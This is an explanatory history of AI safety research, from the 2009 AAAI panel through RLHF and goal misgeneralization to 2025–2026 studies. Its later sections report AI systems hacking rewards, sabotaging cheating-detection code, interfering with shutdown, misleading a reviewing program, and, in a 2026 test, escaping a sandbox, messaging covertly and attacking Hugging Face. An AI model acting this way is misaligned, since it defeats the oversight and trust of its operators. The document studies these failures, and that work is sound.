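That August, the chairs published their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They wrote that the members had reviewed earlier thinking about an intelligence explosion and were sceptical of it and of any large-scale loss of control. The group working on this question wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to explain "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The members still recommended a modest kind of safety research, although they doubted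 the danger that motivated most safety researchers. They thought it would be valuable to find better ways of understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could show how likely one was.

The panel was prompted by publicity about AI rather than by deep learning. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, wrote that AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing, but that interest among non-experts had grown. They mentioned a book and a forthcoming film, both called *The Singularity Is Near*. The field's leaders noticed this publicity, and their first thought was to reassure people. In Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz traces a much longer project to the panel.

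### DeepMind and Stuart Russell

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose learning systems. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and he took part in an interview series on AI risk that LessWrong collected. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who also gave money to safety groups, was an early investor in the company.

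DeepMind fits neither explanation neatly. Its founders took both learning machines and their dangers seriously before AlexNet, so the success of deep learning cannot have alerted them to the dangers. But they were betting that learning would succeed, so they had reason to worry early. Safety advocates had lacked a group of people at the forefront of machine learning who didn't need persuading, and DeepMind gave them one.

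Stuart Russell was the first senior professor to speak up, raising the question of control in a panel at a major AI conference in 2013. In April 2014, in a newspaper article written with Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark, he argued that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term effect on whether anyone can. Both came before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and any large grants, so neither the book nor the money explains Russell's concern. He may have found the argument easier to accept than most of his colleagues did because it concerned an agent that maximises expected utility, the kind he had built his textbook around.

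According to David Krueger, who was by then studying deep learning in Montreal, people in his circle dismissed Russell as a representative of old-fashioned symbolic AI. This was unfair, since Russell had proved a theorem about reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng in 1999, and his standing should have been enough to show that serious AI researchers worried about AI safety. The dismissal also shows how little the deep learning researchers of 2014 felt bound by the opinion of the rest of the field.

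### The reception of *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* came out later in 2014, with praise from Bill Gates on the cover. That October, Elon Musk compared work on AI to summoning a demon. Newspapers reported simplified versions of Bostrom's argument, and Krueger remembers that almost every AI researcher he knew was annoyed by what they regarded as ignorant speculation. They often dismissed the book as philosophy. He thinks they discussed it only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public.

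His laboratory is a good place to test the two explanations because it was perhaps the best in the world for deep learning. Krueger arrived in 2013 and at first kept his worries to himself. He remembers them first coming up over drinks, when a labmate asked what people thought would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said that it would eat the Earth and that things were hard to predict after that. The others looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed surprised that anyone had a view.

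Krueger and Bengio argued at length in early 2015, after Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, played down the danger of AI on Canadian radio. Bengio sent the interview to the laboratory's mailing list, together with an article criticising a new open letter on AI research. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In conversations around that time, Bengio blamed the fears on too much science fiction and pointed out that whales have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. The comparison shows that size alone doesn't make a mind clever, but it doesn't address Bostrom's argument, which was about machines that plan better than people do, whatever their size.

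This episode is evidence against the view that deep learning's success was enough to bring the two fields back into contact. These researchers had seen that success more closely than almost anyone, but they began asking about the control of AI only when newspapers covered a philosopher's book.

For Krueger himself, however, deep learning was a reason to act on an argument he had known for years, about machines taking over. In *Facing AI extinction*, an article for *New Scientist*, Krueger (2023) wrote that before 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. Hinton's online lectures, which drew him into the field, cut his guess of how far away it was from about a century to a couple of decades.

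Krueger is describing a dispute in which he turned out to be early, and he has a low opinion of his opponents' reasoning. But Bengio, who was once on the other side, supports his main point. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he too used to accept the common arguments for dismissing the danger. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he found it hard to feel threatened by systems as incompetent as the ones in his laboratory.

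### The Puerto Rico conference

The open letter that Bengio's article criticised came out of a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded the year before, hosted it. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, both authors of the standard AI textbook and both chairs of the AAAI panel. Tallinn helped pay for the meeting. The organisers kept journalists out and forbade anyone to repeat a participant's remarks without permission, which must have helped people who feared looking foolish.

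One three-hour session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks. The panel that followed included Legg of DeepMind, as well as Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both built on I. J. Good's argument. The group photograph includes Ilya Sutskever, one of the makers of AlexNet, but not Hinton, Bengio or LeCun.

All three did sign the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists them near the top of more than 8,000 signatories. Their signatures do little to contradict Krueger's picture of plain dismissal, because the letter committed them to so little. It does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Its signatories agreed that AI was making steady progress, that research should make it beneficial as well as capable, and that "our AI systems must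 do what we want them to do". It's hard to imagine anyone refusing to sign that, and Wiener could have done so in 1960.

The stronger claims were in a research agenda attached to the letter. It included Steve Omohundro's point that a system pursuing a task has reason to stop people from switching it off. Krueger quoted this point to his laboratory and suspected that the organisers had deliberately toned down the urgency to gain wider support. Even so, some people called the agenda hostile to AI. In the published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) "vigorously contest" this description.

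At least eight of the 25 people on the AAAI panel signed the letter, including Etzioni and both chairs. The panel had already wanted research on verifying what systems do, so signing was less of a change in their views than it might seem. The letter probably mattered most because it let AI researchers publicly support such work without having to say how worried they were.

### Selman's explanation

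Selman's account is the best evidence for the deep learning explanation, because he had co-chaired the panel and could compare attitudes in 2009 with those in 2015. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk in Puerto Rico, he recalled that the panel had seen no need for immediate action. Its members had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Five years later, he said, "a good fraction of AI researchers" felt differently because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

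Selman thought the main reason was that machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent 50 years inventing methods for planning, search and reasoning, and had assumed that something would supply the program with a description of its surroundings, but usually nothing could. His example was Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005 that he said drove around "blind". Once a program could recognise what was in front of it, engineers could connect those older methods to the real world. He credited deep learning with much of the faster progress, which he said the field had not expected.

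These are notes for a single talk, at a conference whose organisers presumably welcomed the message, and Selman did not count how many colleagues had changed their minds. Still, he attributed the change to what machines could now do and didn't mention Bostrom's book. The advocates' influence appears later in the slides, where he proposed building safeguards into AI systems and listed "Friendly AI by design", Yudkowsky's expression from 2001, with Russell's name after it. The idea had started on a mailing list, and it was easier to present to AI researchers once a textbook author had adopted it.

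Selman also admitted that researchers who saw human-level AI approaching did not agree about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically and ban some of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the face recognition and navigation software that such drones would use.

### Musk's money and OpenAI

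Within two weeks of the conference, Musk had pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge announced that most of it would go to technical work on AI (CSER 2015). According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute planned to spend $6 million of Musk's money on a first round of proposals. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

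Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 won grants worth about $7 million in total (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The average grant was roughly $190,000, well under half of the typical US government grant in computer science that Hendrycks and Woodside describe. Grants of that size would not tempt many established professors to change fields. But there had been almost no money for this work before, and the number of applicants suggests that a fair number of researchers were willing to do it if somebody paid, though some were no doubt willing to relabel what they were already doing.

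The winners came from both communities. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received money to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning professor who was president of the AAAI and had been a member of the 2009 panel, received a grant to work on learning systems that can recognize situations they cannot handle. He described his subject as "unknown unknowns", things a designer has not anticipated at all. This is close to the problem in the story about the tanks.

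Kumar also relayed Musk's explanation for funding the research, which was that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and he agreed with them. This account puts the researchers' support before the money, but it leaves out that Musk had likened AI to a demon three months earlier and that another worried donor had helped to pay for the researchers' conference. The publicity, the signatures and the grants each made the next step easier, and advocates had organised all three.

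At the end of 2015 Musk and the investor Sam Altman helped launch OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory that would try to build very capable AI for everyone's benefit. Sutskever left Google to lead its research. The two explanations are hard to separate here, because fear of what a badly run laboratory might do was much of the reason to start a non-profit, and deep learning gave it something promising to build. Safety researchers at OpenAI were in the odd position of working for an organisation that was trying to build what they worried about.

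### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The grants paid machine learning researchers to think about safety, but someone still had to describe what a safety experiment would look like. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did so. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI. The other two, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, had both been in Puerto Rico.

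"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed accidents, which it defined as unintended harmful behaviour caused by the wrong objective, a careless learning process or some other mistake in building the system. It argued that this did not require extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, and that such scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It considered how a robot that cleans an office could go wrong.

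| Problem | How it arises | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers one task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | An easy trick satisfies the objective | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People can check the results only now and then | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
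| Safe exploration | The robot learns by trying things | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The world differs from the training environment | Clean a factory floor with habits it learned in an office |

Little of this was new. In 1994, Karl Sims's simulated creatures had hacked their reward by falling over, and Weld and Etzioni had tried to stop software from causing side effects. But their program needed a person to list the things it must not disturb, whereas Amodei and colleagues asked how a robot that learns could avoid knocking over a vase that nobody had told it to protect.

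A natural idea is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. If *s*₀ is the state of the office at the start, *s* its state now and *d* a measure of the difference, the designer could use

reward = reward for cleaning − *λ* × *d*(*s*, *s*₀)

where *λ* sets how much a change costs. The trouble is that other people change the office too. Suppose *d* simply counts the objects that are different, and that somebody moves a chair while the robot is working. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the office instead with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still.

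| What happens | Changes since the start | Changes compared with the robot standing still |
|---|---|---|
| The robot breaks a vase | 1 | 1 |
| A person moves a chair and the robot leaves it there | 1 | 0 |
| A person moves a chair and the robot puts it back | 0 | 1 |

A robot that is penalized for every change since the start will undo people's work. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing fixes this, but it fails when doing nothing is itself dangerous. For example, a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box can't safely stop. The way change is measured also matters, since a spinning fan may count as never changing or as constantly changing.

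"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discussed penalising a robot for having influence, such as when it carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to pour the water out. An existing measure called empowerment captures how precisely an agent's actions can control what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. A robot penalised for its influence might also smash a vase to remove its option of smashing it later. A third approach was to let a robot learn from many tasks what people generally don't want disturbed, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture.

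Amodei and colleagues presented these ideas as preliminary, which was much of their appeal, because a doctoral student could read the list, build a small simulated office and try to improve on them. Machine learning researchers now had safety problems in a form they knew how to work on, and they did not need to believe in an intelligence explosion to start.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" depended on both the concerns of safety advocates, which Christiano and Steinhardt brought to it, and deep learning, which supplied the methods and much of the motive. It argued that its problems mattered more now because reinforcement learning was improving, agents were working in more complicated settings, and machines were acting with less human supervision. It also suggested that an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, which might explain why people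 had studied the problem so little. That explains the lack of alarm better than it explains the neglect of harmless cases like Sims's.

Krueger thinks the subject gained some legitimacy from the paper and from the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference, also in 2016. Strangers at conferences mostly stopped mocking him. When he told them he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult whose beliefs they were too polite to discuss. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) still called AI safety "a nascent research community" that faced arguments over whether its fears would ever come true. Advocates, grants and a good paper had made the subject acceptable, but most machine learning researchers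 could accept it without changing their own work.

### Language models and the leaders of deep learning

Bengio read Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before publication and understood its argument that people could lose control of superhuman AI. By his own account, the argument did not change his belief that AI research was on a good path. He was glad that some people studied safety, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

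In Puerto Rico, Selman had named the deeper meaning of language as one of the important unknowns. He showed a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and asked which was made of Styrofoam. A person sees at once that it is the table, but in 2015 nobody knew how to get a machine to do this reliably. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more struck by its command of language. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was visibly better at reasoning.

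He was most disturbed by how OpenAI had probably done it. He thought the improvement had likely come from more computing power, longer training and more or better data, with no basic change in the design. His own research had assumed that deliberate reasoning needed something extra, and he had spent over two years on a method that might supply it. If systems had come this far without that addition, they might need very little more. He had expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. Even the end of that range, 2043, is earlier than the date by which researchers told AI Impacts in 2023 that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI.

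Bengio started reading more about AI safety only then, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He admits that it was painful to ask whether his life's work was doing harm, and he thinks researchers brush such thoughts aside because they want to see themselves as good people. He may be reconstructing his reasons afterwards, as people do. His case is still useful because he met the argument and the evidence at different times. He heard the argument from his own student in 2015 and from Russell in 2019, but it moved him only in 2023. He thanks Krueger, among others, at the end of his essay.

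Hinton changed his mind in the same months and left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. As Bengio summarises a talk that Hinton gave at Cambridge that month, his main point was about hardware. Digital computers calculate exactly and can pass what they have learned to one another at enormous speed, while people talking can exchange about 39 bits per second. At 16 bits for each of its 60 million weights, the whole of AlexNet comes to

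60,000,000 × 16 = 960,000,000 bits

which would take about 285 days to read out at the speed of speech, and about a second to send over an ordinary fast connection. Hinton inferred that once machines use the same principles as human intelligence, they will automatically become superhuman.

The advantage Hinton described predated 2023. In 1951 Turing had imagined machines talking to one another to sharpen their wits, and computers had been copying files for decades. It seems to have frightened Hinton once the networks had learned something worth copying. Like Bengio, he responded to what the systems could do, and he understood from the older argument why it might matter.

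### The statement on extinction

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called on AI laboratories to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (Goudarzi, 2023). Bengio was one of the signatories. The danger of AI was still not a normal subject in politics. When a reporter at the White House asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI might kill everyone on Earth, the press secretary laughed. Krueger opened his April article with that scene and asked why more experts were not speaking up.

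Less than six weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published the 22-word statement on extinction risk that Lazar, Howard and Narayanan criticised. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories from the field, including Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Altman. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks compared the moment to the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb.

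Hinton and Bengio signed both the 2015 letter and the 2023 statement, so comparing the two shows roughly how far they had moved. The letter committed them to the view that research on beneficial AI was worthwhile, while the statement made only the claim that most researchers had avoided making in public, that AI poses a risk of extinction. A longer statement would have given signatories more to disagree with. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged that "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks".

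The idea for the statement came from Krueger (CNN, 2023). In an article carried by The Columbian, he said that people used to mock him for his concerns, and that scientists still hesitated because they did not want to seem to be claiming that AI was conscious or "doing something magic". He had been making much the same case since his first years in Montreal. There is little reason to think that Bengio would have signed the same sentence in 2015, so the language models mostly explain why famous researchers signed it. Years of advocacy explain why an organisation was ready to collect their signatures, and why the sentence was about extinction rather than jobs or false information. LeCun had seen the same models and heard the same arguments, but neither persuaded him.

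## Whether the older safety arguments hold for trained networks

Hinton and Bengio took the older safety arguments seriously once they saw what language models could do. But most of those arguments were about ideal agents, and they might not apply to a network that learns its behaviour in training.

Deep learning let researchers test the older safety arguments. They could train a network on a flawed reward and observe what it did, or give it a chance to disable an off switch and count how often it did so.

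### MIRI's machine learning agenda

Even MIRI, where the mathematical approach was centered, turned part of its attention to learning systems. The month after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, MIRI's blog post *New paper* (2016) said the institute would spend about half its time on a new machine learning agenda and the other half on its older work on ideal reasoning, which it renamed "agent foundations". *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out the new agenda and listed eight problems.

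Three of the problems involved keeping people closely in charge: how to train a system to notice when its training leaves a question open, to imitate a competent human, or to act in ways an overseer can assess. The other five concerned systems that act with less supervision, and included giving a system goals about the world instead of its own sensors, limiting its side effects, and removing any incentive to deceive its operators.

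MIRI illustrated two of the ideas with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that can identify ambiguity notices that it doesn't know whether cats are food, and asks. A robot with conservative concepts assumes that they aren't, because leaving something edible out of dinner is the safer mistake. Another idea, mild optimisation, would have a system stop once it had done a job well enough. That would stop Bostrom's machine from endlessly recounting its million paperclips, but researchers would first have to work out how to train a system to behave this way.

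MIRI described agent foundations as starting with the least understood problems, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as starting with those easiest to connect to existing research. The new agenda fell between them. It was meant for a future in which advanced AI arrived fairly soon and developed from the methods of 2016, which is roughly what happened. But MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that the institute had already reduced its work on the agenda, which it found "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It had also begun to study what it called subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping the parts of a system from pursuing their own aims. A version of that problem is now central to the dispute over trained networks, though companies and universities ran most of the experiments on it.

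### The boat, the backflip and the coin

OpenAI published the best-known experiment at the end of 2016, in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. In an internal test, researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players win points by hitting targets along the route. They assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

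The simulated bicycle of 1998 had ridden in circles for much the same reason as the boat. Its makers changed the reward and kept working on the bicycle, whereas Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI published the boat's failure as a result in its own right. The boat earned more points by circling in the lagoon than it could have by finishing the course, so a better learning algorithm would only have learned to circle sooner. This is Wiener's problem of the wrong purpose in a trained network, although the boat did nothing to prevent people from turning it off.

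One of the remedies OpenAI proposed was to have people judge the agent's behaviour. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of doing this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent tries things, and the program records short clips of what it does.
2. A person watches two clips and says which is better.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips people prefer.
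4. The agent trains to get high scores from the reward model, which produces new clips to compare.

If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the reward model's total scores for two clips, its predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^*R*(A) ÷ (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is about 73%. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's score relative to B's so that the prediction better fits the choice. The team used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, though nobody had written a formula for a good one. OpenAI later used a method developed from this one to train ChatGPT.

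This removed the older theory's assumption that a programmer must write the goal out in full. But a person who judges clips can be wrong. In one of the team's tests, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Burden describes the same danger on a larger scale, where a very capable system trained on human approval could get more of it by fooling the people who give it or by taking control of the process that records it. He uses the term "outer alignment problem" for the general difficulty of rewarding what people actually want.

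The inner alignment problem is that a network may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a simple case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using the video game CoinRun. The agent earned its reward only by reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

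| What the agent learned | Coin at the far end | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Reward | Reward |
| Run to the far end | Reward | Usually none |

Both habits earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor the intended one. The experiment is a controlled version of the story about the tanks and, unlike that story, it actually happened. It is a mild example, because the researchers had built the ambiguity into the game, and mixing in some levels with the coin elsewhere greatly reduced the failure. It is also debatable whether the agent had a goal at all or just a habit of running to the right.

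### Cheating and shutdown in language models

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether learning to cheat changes anything else about a system. The researchers gave a language model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

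In a second version, the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both versions, so the reward alone did not determine how the model learned to behave in general. This supports people who say training leaves a network's goals unsettled. It also supports those who think such problems are fixable, because a change of wording prevented most of the other misbehaviour.

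Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested the older prediction about off switches the same year. It gave models easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions said to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. This looks like the coffee calculation, in which an agent disables its switch only because it wants to finish the job. Researchers at Google DeepMind then clarified the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the interference stopped.

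An ideal agent that cares only about its task would have ignored the clearer instructions. The models had apparently been weighing two conflicting instructions, and the original wording did not say which took priority. This is evidence against the simplest form of the older theory, but it is only modestly reassuring about safety, because people don't usually think to specify that allowing shutdown takes priority over finishing the task.

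Cheating by newer models has made their abilities hard to measure. Fortune (2026) reports that METR could not confidently assess the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test it was taking. Anthropic was using a tool that translates a network's internal activity into words, and the translation showed the model considering how to cover its tracks. In another test, the same model got onto the open internet and announced this on several public websites, which would be strange behavior for a model scheming in secret.

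### Machines that correct other machines

Researchers then had to fix the failures these studies found. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI systems could do this work. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce in much smaller models. These included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

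For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. A copy would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and get back a score. It never saw the test questions, and it could not use a stronger model to supply good answers for the small one to imitate. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

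share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would get 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, or half the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero, so a method got no credit unless it improved on every benchmark.

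For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the copies of Claude knew nothing about. The improvement mostly held up in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour, and it carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the copies had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains did not generalise, so a single score was still a poor substitute for the real aim, as it had been for the boat.

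The researchers also compared Claude with people. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored Claude, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people got one attempt and saw no results, while Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck.

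Claude cheated as well, in 39 of the 1,601 methods it submitted. In 26 cases it resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score. In eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans, for instance by disguising training data that copied a benchmark. None of these was among the methods the researchers reported.

In a final test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, since people may one day rely on weaker systems to correct stronger ones. In about 60 hours, Sonnet produced about 2,400 training examples that raised Opus's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

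This is good evidence that researchers can treat a known, measurable failure as an ordinary engineering problem, but it does not cover other kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks, and they note that their agents did little to avoid detection.

### What the critics think the older theory got wrong

Burden summarizes the older argument in a few steps. AI progress will jump suddenly and produce a single system able to dominate the world. Almost any goal would lead such a system to seek resources and resist interference. Building it will therefore end in catastrophe unless its designers are extremely careful.

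Christiano doubts there would be a sudden jump, because when many people are trying to build a technology, a slightly worse version usually comes first. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies and found them rare. The engineer Eric Drexler questioned the assumption of a single system and expected a large collection of services, each with a limited task and limited resources. Burden thinks the argument doesn't need the jump, since people could also lose control gradually to many systems that optimize for slightly wrong targets, such as reducing reported crime when the aim is to reduce crime.

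Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that what is true of almost any goal may not be true of the goals that real systems will have. In his example, an aeroplane has 20 windows that can each be open or shut. All but one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements leave a window open, but aeroplanes fly with their windows shut because engineers choose that arrangement on purpose. He also pointed out that understanding what an operator wants is part of being capable, so it may be hard to build a highly capable machine that misunderstands its instructions.

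Language models made that second argument much stronger. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2023 that MIRI had expected getting human values into a machine to be very difficult, and that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary moral situations about as well as most people. A system like that would correctly answer, if asked, that a person who requests paperclips doesn't want the Earth turned into them.

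Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, both machine learning researchers, went further in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They argued that developers have far more power over a network than anyone has over a person or an animal, because they can read and change every weight and rerun the training as often as they like. In a later essay they argued that the counting argument would also imply that deep learning doesn't work, because far more networks fit the training data and then fail on new examples than fit it and succeed. Since deep learning does work, the number of possible networks is a poor guide to the one that training finds.

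The criticism that safety writers assumed a hand-written goal is fair for Omohundro but less fair for Yudkowsky, whose tank story was about a trained system.

### Why others think the danger remains

MIRI replied to Barnett that it had doubted whether a very capable machine would act on human values, but had never doubted that the machine would understand them.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and two colleagues restated the old worry for neural networks. They expected networks trained on longer and more varied tasks to learn to plan. Human judges would reward some behaviour that only looked good, so training would favour networks skilled at looking good. The networks might then pursue their learned goals in situations unlike those in training, as the CoinRun agent did, but with better plans. This argument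 does not require a hand-written goal or a sudden leap in ability.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case more forcefully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say engineers grow modern AI more than they design it, and they compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar provided energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy, so the taste no longer reliably serves its original purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained machine to acquire equally odd preferences that would become apparent once it had the power to rearrange its surroundings.

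Astral Codex Ten describes the disagreement in terms of two kinds of training. The first language models learned to predict text, which in practice meant imitating people, and critics concluded that such models had no goals to worry about. *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, argued that this was temporary, because companies wanted systems that could finish long tasks, and training on success at programming or hacking would bring back goals. Recent models cheat often, which fits that prediction well.

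Belrose and Pope have a good reply to the comparison with evolution, which is that developers, unlike evolution, can see what they are producing and go back to correct it. But developers can correct only what they notice. Garfinkel's aeroplane analogy has the same limitation, because an engineer can see whether a window is open, but nobody can yet inspect a large network and reliably list its goals.

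Safety researchers are divided about this too. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024, though nobody from MIRI was available. Seven accepted to some degree the story of a misaligned system taking over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about misuse or institutional decay. One of the most common complaints about their own field was that it relied too much on theory.

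### The premise on which they part

Both sides now accept that language models understand most human intentions but sometimes cheat anyway. They disagree about whether a model's good behaviour when people can check it reliably predicts good behaviour when nobody can, or when the model has opportunities it never had in training.

A little probability shows why testing has not settled this. Suppose a network is either honest or has some other goal and behaves well only while people are checking. An honest network passes every test. After a run of passes,

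new odds of a hidden goal = old odds × chance that such a network passes every test

If a network with a hidden goal always passes, the last term is 1 and the odds never change, however many tests it takes. If it fails 1% of tests, its chance of passing 500 in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so passing them all lowers the odds of a hidden goal roughly 150-fold. Critics of the older theory think training rarely produces such networks and that they would often fail tests. Yudkowsky and Soares think the starting odds are high and that a sufficiently clever system would almost never fail.

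Some observations would help decide between the pessimists and the optimists. Researchers can deliberately train networks to have hidden goals and test whether other researchers can find those goals without being told what they are. If this worked dependably on the most capable models, and the same tools found nothing in models trained normally, that would count against the pessimists. It would count against the optimists if systems regularly pursued something that no task gave them a reason to pursue, such as staying in operation after the work was finished, or if fixing the known failures in each new model improved its test results but not its behavior in actual use.

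The pessimists also have to accept a test like this, rather than answer every reassuring result by saying that the system was not yet powerful enough.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An unplanned incident provided evidence in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' safeguards for the test. The models escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

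OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, examine what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.

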